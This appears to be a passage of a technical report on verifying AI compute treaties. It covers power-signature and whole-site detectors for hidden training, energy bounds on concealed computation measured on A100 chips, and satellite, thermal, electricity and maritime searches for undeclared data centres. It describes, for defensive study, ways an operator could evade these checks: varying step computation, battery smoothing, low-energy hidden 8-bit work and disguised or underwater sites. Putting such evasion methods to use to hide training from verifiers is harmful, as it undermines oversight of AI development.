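None of this proves that the reference was recorded while no training was running. The operator controls the machine used for the recording, so the verifier has to make sure that the operator could not train on it at the time. Baker and colleagues propose that the verifier record the signatures on its own trusted chips instead. This prevents the operator from cheating during the recording, but the signatures then have to match those of different chips in a different building, which nobody has yet tested for this method.

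A real operator would also need a much longer reference than Kimpson's, which covered three activities of one small model. A cloud company might serve dozens of models, update its software every week and see demand change through the day. Kimpson did not test how much the recording work or the number of false alarms would increase as the declaration grew.

### False alarms across thousands of chips

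One false alarm in 8.8 hours is tolerable for one chip. At the same rate, 10,000 chips would raise more than 1,100 false alarms an hour, far more than inspectors could investigate.

This calculation assumes that every chip behaves like Kimpson's, which was idle for 8.35 of the 8.8 hours, including when the single false alarm occurred. The monitor recorded less than half an hour of declared text generation and raised no alarm, but a sample that short is compatible with up to 6.3 false alarms an hour. At that rate, 10,000 busy chips would produce 63,000 an hour. The true figure could also be far below 1,100, and only longer recordings of busy chips would narrow the range.

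A large training run uses many chips at once, so a verifier could reduce the false-alarm problem by counting simultaneous alarms across chips. If each chip gives one ten-second false alarm every 8.8 hours, about three of the 10,000 chips would be in false alarm at any moment. A hidden run on 1,000 chips would set off about 1,000 alarms together. The verifier could ignore anything below 20 simultaneous alarms, since chance alone would almost never produce 20. An operator could still train on 19 chips, but reaching 10^25 FLOP would take more than 40 years.

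At 6.3 false alarms an hour, about 175 chips would be falsely flagged at any moment, and the verifier might have to set the limit at 250. An operator that stayed just below that limit could finish a run of 10^24 FLOP in about four months.

Pooling works this well only if false alarms on different chips are independent, and often they would not be. A software update or a sudden change in what users ask for could make thousands of chips depart from the reference in the same minute, which is the pattern the verifier expects from a large hidden run. The verifier could ask the operator to announce updates in advance and record new signatures for them, but each new recording is another chance to contaminate the reference.

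Both studies of the coil also leave out most of what a frontier operator could do. Each used a single card, so neither tested several GPUs exchanging updates. Kimpson's model had 168 million weights, thousands of times fewer than a large modern model. Kimpson's study also did not test the disguise that had worked best in Gargiulo and Kulp's. Most importantly, nobody in either study adjusted a disguise in response to the detector's scores, which a state with the same card and coil could do in private.

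### One meter for a whole site

A verifier could avoid fitting thousands of coils by metering the power of a whole building. Such a meter is too slow to measure changes within a single training step, but it can detect the steps themselves. During training, thousands of chips compute at the same time and then wait while they exchange updates, so the cluster's power draw rises and falls about once a second.

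Measurements from real data centres support this. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites a study of language models in cloud data centres in which the synchronised peaks of training came within about 3% of the maximum rated power, while inference left about 21% of that power unused. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) describes site power that falls from nearly full load towards 20–25% within seconds when many chips go idle together, then recovers just as quickly.

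*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a detector for this rhythm. Every step waits for the slowest chip, so an overheating GPU or a congested link changes the time between steps. Because the rhythm drifts in this way, a test that looks for one fixed frequency loses the signal.

Their detector borrows a method that physicists use to search for gravitational waves. It cuts five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second frames. For each frame $j$ and frequency $k$, it calculates $L_j(k)$, which measures how strongly the power fluctuates at that frequency compared with others in the frame. It then looks for the path through the $N$ frames with the best score:

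$$V = \frac{1}{N}\max_{k_1,\dots,k_N}\left[\sum_{j=1}^{N} L_j(k_j) - \sum_{j=2}^{N}|k_j-k_{j-1}|\right]$$

The second sum penalises each jump in frequency. Training leaves one strong line that moves slowly, so some path can follow it and score well. Ordinary inference fluctuates at many frequencies at once, and a path that jumps between them is penalised too often to score well. The detector reports training when $V$ passes a threshold.

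In simulations, this caught at least 96% of undisguised training runs in a single five-minute window, with false alarms in 1% of windows. When the rhythm drifted moderately, a simpler test for a fixed frequency caught only 23%. An ordinary meter would be enough if it took at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33%.

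A false-alarm rate of 1% per five-minute window would mean about three false alarms a day at each site, since a day has 288 windows. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combine the windows into one decision, using the same kind of running bet that Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues used to detect hidden data in a model's answers. Kimpson's group sets the alarm at a score of 1,000 instead. In 2,000 simulated days of honest work, the alarm sounded three times.

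They also simulated eight kinds of disguise. Lowering the training run's share of the site's AI power to as little as 20% hid nothing. They did not test smaller shares, such as the 10% for 10,000 chips hidden among 100,000. Only varying the amount of computing in each step by a large factor worked well. The best version of this disguise hid 73% of the five-minute windows. Over a full day, the combined test still detected 87% of these runs, but nearly all of the remaining 13% would have escaped detection however long the monitoring continued.

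This disguise does not slow the chips, but the model learns less from the same amount of computing. When Kimpson and colleagues trained a small model with 30 million weights, the best-hidden version needed 93% more computing to reach the same result, and another version needed 267% more. Nobody has checked whether the 93% figure holds for large models, but if it did, a run at the EU threshold would take about 13 million chip-hours instead of 7 million.

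All the detection results come from simulated power traces. The training part of the simulation uses published figures for real data centres, but Kimpson and colleagues had to build the inference part themselves and have not compared it with measurements. This matters for false alarms because some honest inference also has a regular rhythm. A group of servers that only read prompts, or a large batch of model tests, might look like training. On one A100, the card's own power controller produced a slow rhythm within the range the detector searches.

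Batteries could also hide the power swings of training from the meter. Data-centre operators already want to smooth out these swings because they strain the electricity grid. A large enough battery could discharge while the chips compute and recharge while they wait, so the meter would show a steady load. The verifier could instead place a meter between the battery and the chips, or on the battery itself, where the same swings would appear. If the batteries are inside each rack, the meters would have to be there too, and much of the saving from using one meter would disappear.

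### What the traces may reveal

A detailed recording of a chip's electricity use could reveal more than the verifier needs. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) extracted a neural network's weights from the electromagnetic signals of a GPU's matrix-multiplying circuits. They also detected leakage from a language model from a metre away, through glass. Operators can therefore reasonably object to a rival's sensor beside their chips.

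Users' text may also be at risk. Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, reconstructed 91.2% of the tokens in short passages using only a list of which parts, or "experts", of a mixture-of-experts model had processed each token. They started with this list, but point to physical side channels as one way an attacker might get it. No experiment described here recovered weights or text from a coil on a supply cable, but none shows that this is impossible.

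The simplest protection is to record less. Gargiulo and Kulp's accuracy hardly fell when they kept one reading in 256, so the verifier could use a digitiser that physically cannot sample faster than that reduced rate. A site meter that takes a few readings a second should reveal much less about a model or its users, though it would still show a competitor when training runs start, how long each step takes and how often the cluster breaks down.

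Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors examine the readings only on site, with the operator's staff present, as the IAEA does at nuclear facilities. The operator could also take apart a random sample of the sensors to look for hidden functions. A computer that both sides trust could process the readings and release only the alarms. But if an alarm goes off, the verifier will want to see the readings that triggered it, and an honest operator may have a good reason to refuse.

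## How much hidden computing a power meter can miss

Limits on training cap the amount of computing, and every operation uses energy. A verifier could therefore try to check the amount with an electricity meter. It would subtract the energy the declared work needed from the reading and treat the rest as possibly used for hidden work. Kimpson and colleagues calculated how much this method could miss, using measurements from Nvidia's A100, in a study from October 2026, revised that November.

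The verifier's task is made easier by two assumptions, that the meter is perfectly accurate and tamper-proof and that the declared work really ran. In practice, the verifier would have to confirm the second by other means, such as re-execution. The operator controls everything else, including the data, the number format and the chip's clock speed. Even with these assumptions, the meter alone is a weak check.

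### Why the same energy can pay for different amounts of work

Much of the energy used in a calculation goes into switching tiny circuits between 0 and 1, so the total depends on how many bits switch and at what voltage. Kimpson and colleagues measured how much the energy varies by multiplying matrices of the same size in 60 combinations of number format, data and memory use. Each multiplication used the same number of operations.

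The combination that used the least energy was 8-bit whole numbers that were all zero, at 0.786 picojoules (pJ, trillionths of a joule) per operation. The one that used the most was 32-bit numbers chosen to make as many bits as possible switch, at 19.5 pJ, or about 25 times as much. Number format had the largest effect, typically changing the energy by a factor of 13.5. Varying only the data changed it by a factor of 1.88, and fetching the data from more distant memory added 4%. The researchers could not change the voltage, but they estimate that doing so could add another factor of about 1.5.

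Other tests confirm that a chip's power draw depends on the data it processes. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) cites a 2022 experiment in which an A100 drew 67% more power when multiplying random numbers than fixed ones, and a 2024 study that found differences of nearly 40%. The likely reason, according to *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (2022), is that random inputs make more bits switch. The GPU in that study had 3,456 units for multiplying and adding, each with 192 input bits that could switch in any cycle.

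This weakens Rahman and Tajdari's argument that the backward pass must use extra energy. The argument holds if everything else stays the same, but three 16-bit operations use at most about 6.6 pJ, while a single 32-bit operation can use 19.5 pJ.

### Two limits on hidden work

Energy and time each limit how much hidden work a chip can do. We measure work as a share of the chip's full capacity, which is the number of operations it could do in the same period at its rated speed in the declared format. The declared load $h$ is the share that the declared work uses.

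Start with energy. Suppose a declared operation can cost anything from $r_{lo}$ to $r_{hi}$. The verifier doesn't know the true cost, so it can raise an alarm only if the meter reads more than the declared work could have used at $r_{hi}$. An operator that does the work at $r_{lo}$ can spend the difference on hidden operations. If each of those costs at least $r_{cov}$, every declared operation can pay for up to

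$$s = \frac{r_{hi} - r_{lo}}{r_{cov}}$$

hidden ones.

The chip also draws power for things other than computing, such as leakage current. The verifier knows this idle power only within a range, so an operator that keeps it low gains some more energy to spend. If the range is $\Delta P$ watts wide and the chip's rated speed is $F$ operations a second, this pays for hidden work equal to a share

$$b = \frac{\Delta P}{r_{cov}F}$$

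of full capacity. The energy limit on hidden work is therefore $hs + b$.

The time limit is simpler. The declared work takes at least a share $h$ of the chip's time, which leaves $1-h$ for anything else. If the hidden work uses a format that runs $g$ times as fast as the declared one, at most $(1-h)g$ fits. Hidden work must respect both limits, so the most that the verifier could miss is

$$\beta(h) = \min\left[\,hs + b,\ (1-h)g\,\right]$$

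More declared work provides more cover but leaves less time. The operator does best where the two limits meet:

$$h^* = \frac{g-b}{s+g}, \qquad \beta^* = \frac{g(s+b)}{s+g}$$

### The bound for an A100

In the main example, the operator declares work in 16-bit numbers and the verifier has confirmed the format, so each declared operation uses between 1.10 and 2.19 pJ. The hidden work uses 8-bit integers, which the A100 processes twice as fast, so $g = 2$.

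To find how much energy a hidden operation uses, Kimpson and colleagues ran a fixed burst of declared work in a ten-second window, followed by varying amounts of hidden work, and left the chip idle for the rest. Each extra 8-bit operation added about 0.53 pJ. They used 0.51 pJ, the lower end of the statistical range, to be safe. Both figures are lower than the 0.786 pJ they measured for 8-bit operations in the first experiment, because that measurement includes a share of the power the chip would have drawn anyway.

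With these figures, $s = (2.19-1.10)/0.51 = 2.14$. An operator that declares 100 operations could have up to 109 pJ to spare, enough for 214 hidden operations.

Idle power ranged from 62.9 watts on a cold card to 96.2 watts just after heavy work. Allowing for a 5% error in the readings widens that gap from 33.3 to 41.2 watts. Hidden operations at the A100's rated 16-bit speed of 312 trillion a second would draw about 159 watts, so the share of that speed the gap could hide is $b = 41.2/159 = 0.26$.

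| Declared load | Energy limit | Time limit | Most that the meter could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.47 | 1.80 | 0.47 |
| 20% | 0.69 | 1.60 | 0.69 |
| 42% | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 60% | 1.54 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 80% | 1.97 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

In the worst case, at a declared load of 42%, the hidden operations could total 1.16 times the number the chip could do in the whole period if it worked only in the declared format. This is possible because the hidden operations are 8-bit, which run twice as fast, and can fill the remaining 58% of the time.

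At declared loads of 42% or more, the operator could fill all the spare time with hidden work, and the total energy could still be consistent with the declaration. The meter limits hidden work only at lower loads. At 10%, for example, it rules out about three-quarters of the hidden work that would otherwise fit in the spare time.

Kimpson and colleagues expect an operator hiding the training of a frontier model to use 16-bit numbers, because they consider 8-bit whole numbers unsuitable for training such a model from scratch. Hidden 16-bit operations run no faster than the declared work and use at least 0.76 pJ each, so the worst case falls to 0.66. The 16-bit assumption is weaker for newer chips such as the H100, which can also calculate with 8-bit floating-point numbers.

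### An attack that passed the energy test

The 1.16 figure assumes that the operator can combine the declared work that uses the least energy, the lowest idle power and the hidden work that uses the least energy. A single real program may not combine all three, so Kimpson and colleagues also tried to cheat the test on an actual A100.

The experiment compared pairs of ten-second runs. In the honest run, the chip did its declared 16-bit work on data that took a lot of energy to process, then sat idle. In the cheating run, it did the same number of declared operations on data that took less energy, then added 8-bit work until its energy use matched the honest run's. The cheating run passed if it used no more energy than the honest average plus three standard deviations.

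| Declared load | Hidden work that passed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.19 |
| 15% | 0.29 |
| 21.6% | 0.41 |

At the 10% load, the two kinds of run averaged 1,291 and 1,279 joules, a difference of 0.9%. The 0.41 result was the largest that passed, by a narrow margin, whereas the formula gives 0.72 for the same load. The gap arose partly because the programs did not reach the extremes of energy use that the formula allows. They also ran below the chip's rated speed, so the hidden work no longer fitted in the time when the declared load was above about 24%. Using the speeds the researchers achieved would lower the worst case from 1.16 to 0.91, but a more skilful operator might write faster programs.

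The true worst case for this chip and these conditions therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16. If the hidden work has to be useful, the operator may not reach even 0.41. The hidden operations in the attack used 0.54 pJ each, close to the energy needed to multiply zeros, which produces nothing of value. The declared work also used unusually little energy. In a separate test, random numbers meant to resemble real data used about as much energy as the most demanding pattern, so an operator serving a genuine model might have little energy to spare. The operator could perhaps free up more by declaring a model padded with layers that do nothing, as in the Hollow-LLM attack on zero-knowledge proofs, since many of the numbers in those layers could be zeros.

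### What else the verifier could check

Kimpson and colleagues then worked out how far extra information would lower the bound. Each row in this table keeps the conditions of the rows above it.

| What the verifier knows or assumes | What changes | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| The format of the declared work | Starting point | 1.16 |
| The energy cost of the declared work, from running it again at a known clock speed | Uncertainty per declared operation falls from 1.09 to 0.05 pJ | 0.34 |
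| Hidden work resembles one of two tested pieces of a language model | Cheapest hidden operation rises from 0.51 to 2.53 pJ | 0.071 |
| The chip was never cold | Uncertainty in idle power falls from 41.2 to 31.3 watts | 0.059 |

Checking the format is realistic if the verifier can already repeat some of the declared work on trusted machines, because measuring the energy during the same re-run takes little extra effort. The trusted chips must use nearly the same energy as the operator's. When the researchers repeated their measurements on three more A100s, the results agreed to within 2–3%. The match would be worse across different types of chip. An uncertainty of 0.2 pJ, which the researchers use to represent chips from different makers, would raise the 0.34 to about 0.54.

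The known clock speed is the biggest obstacle. Chips raise their voltage to run faster, and the energy per operation grows with the square of the voltage. If the verifier repeats the work at one speed and the operator ran it at another, the energy costs could differ by about 50%, and re-execution would then leave the worst case near 1. Kimpson and colleagues suggest three ways to learn the clock speed:

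- The chip could sign a report of its own speed.
- The data centre could lock all its chips to one speed.
- An antenna beside the rack could pick up the chip's electromagnetic signals, which would also reveal the voltage, since the two are linked.

None of these is ready for use against an operator who cheats. Signed reports would need protected sensors inside the chip, and somebody would have to enforce the locked speed. The antenna is attractive because the verifier could own it, but the study did not test one.

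The drop from 0.34 to 0.071 depends on an assumption about the operator that the verifier doesn't check. The researchers measured an 8-bit version of one layer from Pythia-6.9B, a small language model, as it processed real text. Each operation used 2.54 pJ in one configuration and 3.21 pJ in the other, about five to six times as much as multiplying zeros. We can reasonably expect useful work to take more energy than useless work, but two configurations of one layer can't establish the minimum. The measurements also exclude the backward pass and weight updates of training.

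For hidden training, the 16-bit assumption is easier to defend. Combined with re-execution at a known clock speed, it gives a worst case of 0.23. That figure is still based on the energy used to multiply 16-bit zeros, so the bound for real training, which Kimpson and colleagues did not measure, might be much lower.

The verifier can safely assume that the chip was never cold, because a chip that has just done the declared work can't still be in its unused state. With this assumption, about 70% of the remaining uncertainty comes from idle power. If the verifier could measure idle power directly with a trusted sensor, the worst case would fall from 0.059 to 0.030.

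On a large cluster, even these small fractions amount to a lot of computing. At their rated speed, 100,000 A100s could do about 9.8 × 10^26 operations in a year. If the bound for one chip held for all of them, a bound of 0.059 would allow 5.8 × 10^25 hidden operations, nearly six times the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP. That would rule out a hidden run of 10^26 operations within the year, but a bound of 0.23 would not. To rule out a run of 10^25, the verifier would need a bound of about 0.01, which none of these measures achieves.

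### How reliable the A100 figures are

The formula should apply to any chip, but the numbers come from one chip model, the A100, released in 2020. Kimpson and colleagues used seven of them and took most of the main measurements on one.

The researchers also measured energy with the chip's own counter instead of the external meter a verifier would use. Nvidia doesn't publish an accuracy figure for this counter on the A100, so they used its 5% margin for power readings on much older chips. *Part-time Power Measurements* (2023), which tested more than 70 GPUs, found that the power sensors on the A100 and H100 sample only 25% of the running time and miss whatever happens in between. It is unclear whether the energy counter has the same gaps. Any gaps should matter less for the steady, repetitive work in these experiments than for work that changes quickly.

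An external meter would not rely on the chip's sensors, but its readings would include power used for cooling and power lost in the power supply. The operator can influence both, so idle power would be more uncertain. Calibration errors would also matter, because longer observation averages out random noise but does not correct a meter that always reads 1% low.

The cloud service hosting the chips did not let the researchers set clock speeds, so the chips chose their own, which stayed between 1,335 and 1,410 megahertz in the main tests. A real operator could choose a much lower speed and voltage, so that both declared and hidden operations used less energy than any in the study. The true worst case might then exceed 1.16, so a verifier shouldn't treat that figure as a guaranteed maximum.

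The researchers have not extended the formula to a whole data centre either. An operator with thousands of chips can choose how to divide declared work among them and which format each chip uses. Some combinations might hide more computing than the single-chip formula suggests.

### Why classifiers seem to do so much better

The energy test's worst case of 1.16 is compatible with classifiers recognising training from a chip's current or activity 97–98% of the time. The test uses only total energy, while a classifier such as the one in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* uses only the pattern over time.

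In the attack on the energy test, the honest run worked and then sat idle, while the cheating run filled the idle time with more work. A second-by-second power recording would probably have shown the difference, but the test compared only total energy. Kimpson and colleagues agree that a verifier could learn more from the full recording because a real chip is limited in how quickly it can change its power draw.

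Recognising a pattern does not show how much computing produced it. The signature check in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* flagged every window in three runs that mixed hidden training with declared inference, although training took about 25% of the time in one run and 75% in another.

The results also rest on different assumptions about the operator. The bound allows any combination of energy use within the measured ranges, whether or not anyone knows how to achieve it. Detection rates apply only to the disguises researchers tried. An operator with a better disguise could fool a classifier completely, but every hidden operation would still use energy.

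If an agreement allows small training runs and bans large ones, a verifier needs to both detect runs and determine their size. In their study of whole-site power, Kimpson and colleagues note that their detector would also find the permitted runs. Determining a run's size would require measuring total energy, which is weak evidence if the operator cheats.

Another option is to count time instead of operations. Baker and colleagues recognised in 2025 that there was no simple way to work out a chip's rate of computation from outside measurements. They proposed counting the hours when each chip was active, or accepting only the hours when its power or data traffic matched the declared work and treating the rest as unexplained.

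The signature check gives a first idea of how precise that could be. On the test day, it wrongly flagged 0.6% of the windows in which the chip was generating text, as declared. At that rate, it would leave about 0.6% of an honest operator's text-generation hours unexplained. A training run at the EU threshold would take slightly more, 0.8% of a year's chip-hours on 100,000 H100s. But the 0.6% comes from less than half an hour of declared work, and the comparison holds only if the check misses no hidden training.

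## Finding undeclared data centres

Every check described so far starts from a chip or building the verifier already knows about. To catch an operator with another 20,000 chips in an undeclared warehouse, the verifier has to find the warehouse from outside or notice from factory records that the chips are missing.

### From a satellite image to a number of chips

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates the computing power of data centres from public evidence. The method in Epoch AI's *Methodology* goes roughly like this:

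1. Get a rough location from news reports, company announcements, social media or permit files.
2. Date the construction. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellite are coarse, but they show when builders cleared the land and put up the buildings.
3. Buy sharper images and look for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. Together, these distinguish a data centre from a warehouse or factory.
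4. Identify the type of cooling equipment and count the units and their fans. A formula based on the specifications of hundreds of products converts these counts into the amount of heat the site can remove.
5. Convert the cooling into "IT power", the power available to the computing equipment. This works because nearly all the electricity the equipment uses turns into heat.
6. Divide the IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and network. If the chip type is unknown, Epoch AI infers it from what the owner was buying at the time.

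Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, provides a test of the formula. Builders started clearing the land in November 2021, and Epoch AI estimates that the first building was running by April 2024, six months after it got its roof. One building has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, for which the formula gives a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW). A permit lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 MW.

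That is an excellent match, but only for cooling. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts each building's IT power at 79 MW, less than half of what the towers could cool. Spare cooling might explain the difference, though Epoch AI doesn't say so there.

Epoch AI expects its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. Where it had another figure for comparison, its cooling formula gave between 77% and 118% of that figure, but Epoch AI had adjusted the formula using the same data. Mistaking one kind of equipment for another can cause much larger errors. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1,500 MW, far too much for a building of that size.

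A power estimate that is off by a factor of 1.4 could miss many chips at a declared site. Omaha has an estimated 237 MW of IT power, so the true figure could be 332 MW. At the site's current efficiency, the extra 95 MW could run about 80,000 H100-equivalents. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) lists secret rooms in declared data centres among the places where an operator might hide chips, and satellite images won't reveal such rooms. Baker and colleagues suggest borrowing the IAEA's "design information verification", in which inspectors check a building against its plans.

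### Construction and heat

Satellite images can expose false claims about sites whose location is known. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares images of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with announcements by its builder, Khazna. On 21 April 2025, Khazna said the steel structures were complete. An image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and the steel frame was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but its promised opening date also slipped by more than a year.

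The second case is xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis. The company had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines, but aerial photographs from April 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite image from that October showed 12. A treaty verifier could use similar images to check whether a site was growing beyond its declared size.

Searching for an unknown site is much harder. The Federation of American Scientists considers ordinary satellite images poorly suited to it, because even very large data centres can look like generic industrial buildings. Epoch AI found an Amazon site in Mississippi by searching images of one county, but a newspaper had already named the company and the area. Epoch AI recognised the buildings because they looked like Amazon's in Indiana.

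Searching a whole country would also be expensive. Commercial satellite images start at about $15 per square kilometre, so one pass over a country the size of China would cost at least $144 million, though a government with its own satellites would not pay that price. Scher and Thiergart add that images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from other kinds.

Heat images can help show whether a building is in use. In March 2026 the British company SatVu launched HotSat-2, which takes heat images by day and night with pixels 3.5 metres across. Heat images from the older Landsat-8 satellite have pixels 100 metres across. A 10 MW data centre needs a building of about 2,000 square metres, which would cover about 160 pixels in a HotSat-2 image but a fifth of one pixel in a Landsat-8 image.

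At the finer resolution, warm cooling equipment and roofs should be visible. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a working data centre might also stay within a narrow temperature range all day, because its chips never stop. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* claims that heat images show when a site starts running, but SatVu sells the images, and the Federation of American Scientists still lists heat imaging as a subject for future research. Heat also doesn't show what the computers are doing. SatVu has used its images to monitor cryptocurrency mines, which also run hot day and night. According to DataCentreNews UK, the company says a future group of satellites could photograph a site up to 20 times a day.

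### How small a site can be before it blends in

In 2025 Joshua Clymer built a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every site above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW.

Four sites are too few to locate the limit precisely. The sample has no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the program might work well at 5 MW or fail at 9. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their limit of 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw about 10 MW, is based on this one analysis. They also note that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

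The equipment outside the building gives a physical reason to expect a limit of this kind.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling equipment | Where else it is common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Tall cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Much larger buildings |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, offices |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 43% of US commercial buildings |

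A cooling tower stands out beside a 10 MW data centre because few buildings that small have one. In the United States, 3% of commercial buildings smaller than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. A 1 MW data centre does not need a cooling tower, and a 0.1 MW data centre fits in a 12-metre container.

Builders choose cooling towers because they save money at large sites, but an operator trying to hide could pay more to do without them. Some honest operators already use designs that are hard to recognise. Epoch AI says Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips produce more heat in the same space.

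### False alarms across a country

Koopmanschap and Barten do not report how often Clymer's program mistook other buildings for data centres. Without that figure, nobody can say whether the program would be useful for searching a country. The following example therefore uses assumed rates. Suppose a country has five million commercial buildings and five hidden data centres, and the program finds all five.

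| Assumed false-alarm rate | Innocent buildings flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 5,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 500 | 1 in 100 |

Even a program that wrongly flagged one building in a thousand would give inspectors 5,000 false positives. A simple rule that flagged every smaller building with a cooling tower would produce up to 150,000 flags, based on the American figure of 3%. Looking only for the tall arrays used at 10 MW sites would reduce that number by an unknown amount.

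A second source of evidence could shorten the list. If electricity records cleared 99% of the 5,000 buildings, 50 would remain. Koopmanschap and Barten describe images and electricity records as independent, which would justify multiplying the two rates in this way. Although the measurements are separate, their errors are probably correlated. A refrigerated warehouse has large cooling units and uses a lot of power all night, so it could look like a data centre in both the images and the records. If the records cleared only 80% of the flagged buildings, inspectors would still have 1,000 to visit.

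### More computing from the same power

A limit in megawatts becomes less useful as chips improve, because each new generation does more computing with the same power. Omaha has 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW, or about 8,400 per 10 MW. Epoch AI projects 904,000 on 395 MW for the third quarter of 2028, or about 23,000 per 10 MW.

These figures average over old and new chips. The fifth building in the projection adds 401,000 H100-equivalents on 79 MW, or about 51,000 per 10 MW.

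| Chips at a 10 MW site | H100-equivalents | Time for a run of 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| H100s | 10,000 | 29 days |
| Omaha's projected average in 2028 | 23,000 | 13 days |
| Omaha's projected fifth building | 51,000 | 6 days |

With the newest chips, 10,000 H100-equivalents would need only about 2 MW of IT power, a range in which Clymer's program missed every site. The projection could be wrong, because work on the fourth and fifth buildings had not begun in May 2026. Epoch AI also counts H100-equivalents by peak speed on 8-bit numbers, and the newest chips' advantage in a training run could be smaller. Still, if a treaty relied on finding 10 MW sites, its members would have to keep lowering the limit on computing power per site or accept larger hidden runs.

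### Electricity records

Most commercial buildings use much less power at night, whereas a data centre's use stays high. A verifier with access to a utility's records could therefore search for large, steady loads.

Many other customers fit that description. At 10 MW they include aluminium smelters, paper mills, chip factories and large hospitals. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each. At 1 MW they also include supermarkets and cold-storage warehouses. There are also many ordinary data centres. In 2023 Pilz and Heim estimated that the world had 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. They thought the first range was probably too low.

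Measuring power more often might distinguish training from some of these loads. A smelter's power draw should not have the rhythm that Kimpson and colleagues' site-power detector is designed to pick up. But the detector needs far more frequent readings than a utility takes for billing, and nobody has tested it on smelters or paper mills.

The utility would also have to cooperate, and under a treaty it might belong to the state that is cheating. An operator could avoid the utility by generating its own power, but the generators would be evidence too. The gas turbines at Colossus, for example, were visible from the air. Internet traffic is less helpful, because the chips in a training run exchange most of their data inside the building.

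### Underground and under water

An underground data centre has no roof or cooling equipment for a satellite to photograph, although it must still release its heat somewhere. Sensors on the surface can pick up sound, electromagnetic signals, or vibration from fans and compressors. They have to be close to the site, so Koopmanschap and Barten regard them as a way to confirm a suspicion rather than to search a country. An operator could also defeat them by damping the vibration. Satellites are more likely to detect the site during construction, but a state could present the digging as mining or civil engineering.

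The sea is another possible hiding place. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) considered whether a state could secretly train a large model there on 100,000 H100-equivalents. The site would need 150–200 MW of power and 75 to 100 sealed pods of 2 MW each, spread over 1.7 to 9 hectares of seabed.

Existing underwater sites are tiny by comparison. Microsoft's Project Natick ran 864 servers, none with GPUs, on 240 kilowatts off Orkney from 2018 to 2020. The Chinese company Highlander had about 800 servers in two commercial modules off Hainan in 2025.

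Cooling would be manageable, and so would power, since undersea cables already carry far more than 200 MW. The main obstacle would be repairs. Less than 1% of Natick's servers failed in two years, but large training runs also suffer from faulty network connections, which technicians usually fix by hand. An underwater operator would need many spare links and chips, and would probably still fall behind schedule.

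The heat might not show at the surface. If a current carries it away, the water warms by roughly

$$\Delta T = \frac{P}{c\,v\,w\,d}$$

where $P$ is the heat in watts, $c$ is the energy needed to warm a cubic metre of water by one degree, $v$ is the speed of the current, $w$ is the width of the site and $d$ is the depth over which the heat mixes. For a 200 MW site 100 metres wide, with a current of 0.17 metres a second and mixing over 10 metres, the rise is 0.3°C. Natural variation is about that large, and coastal currents are usually faster. In a calm lake, Teague and colleagues calculate a rise of 0.7–2.4°C, which would be much easier to notice.

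Underwater microphones might pick up the hum of an underwater data centre's transformers, but only within about 5 to 20 km. Territorial waters extend 22 km from the coast, so the verifier would need permission or a covert operation. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations hum at the same frequency, so the sound would not identify a data centre. Sonar on a small underwater vehicle could map the data centre's pods directly, but the vehicle's noise could alert the state hiding them.

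Ship tracking looks more promising. Only about 60 ships in the world can lay undersea cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of those can lay the heavy power cables that an underwater data centre would need. Cable ships carry transponders that broadcast their position. If a crew turns one off, satellite radar can still detect the ship, though it can't detect the pods under water. Satellites could also watch the few shipyards able to build large pressure vessels. These methods would miss a site finished before the agreement began, unless repair ships kept visiting it.

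Teague and colleagues conclude that underwater sites are possible but less likely than underground ones or data centres disguised as ordinary industrial buildings. A disguised building is the easiest to set up, because trucks can deliver the equipment in normal shipments and nobody would wonder about the staff. Koopmanschap and Barten think a verifier could not rule out actively concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the largest would be difficult to hide.

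### Counting chips from the factory

A verifier can also estimate how many chips could be hidden, without knowing where they are, by adding up all the chips ever made and subtracting those it can account for. The remainder is the most chips a hidden cluster could contain.

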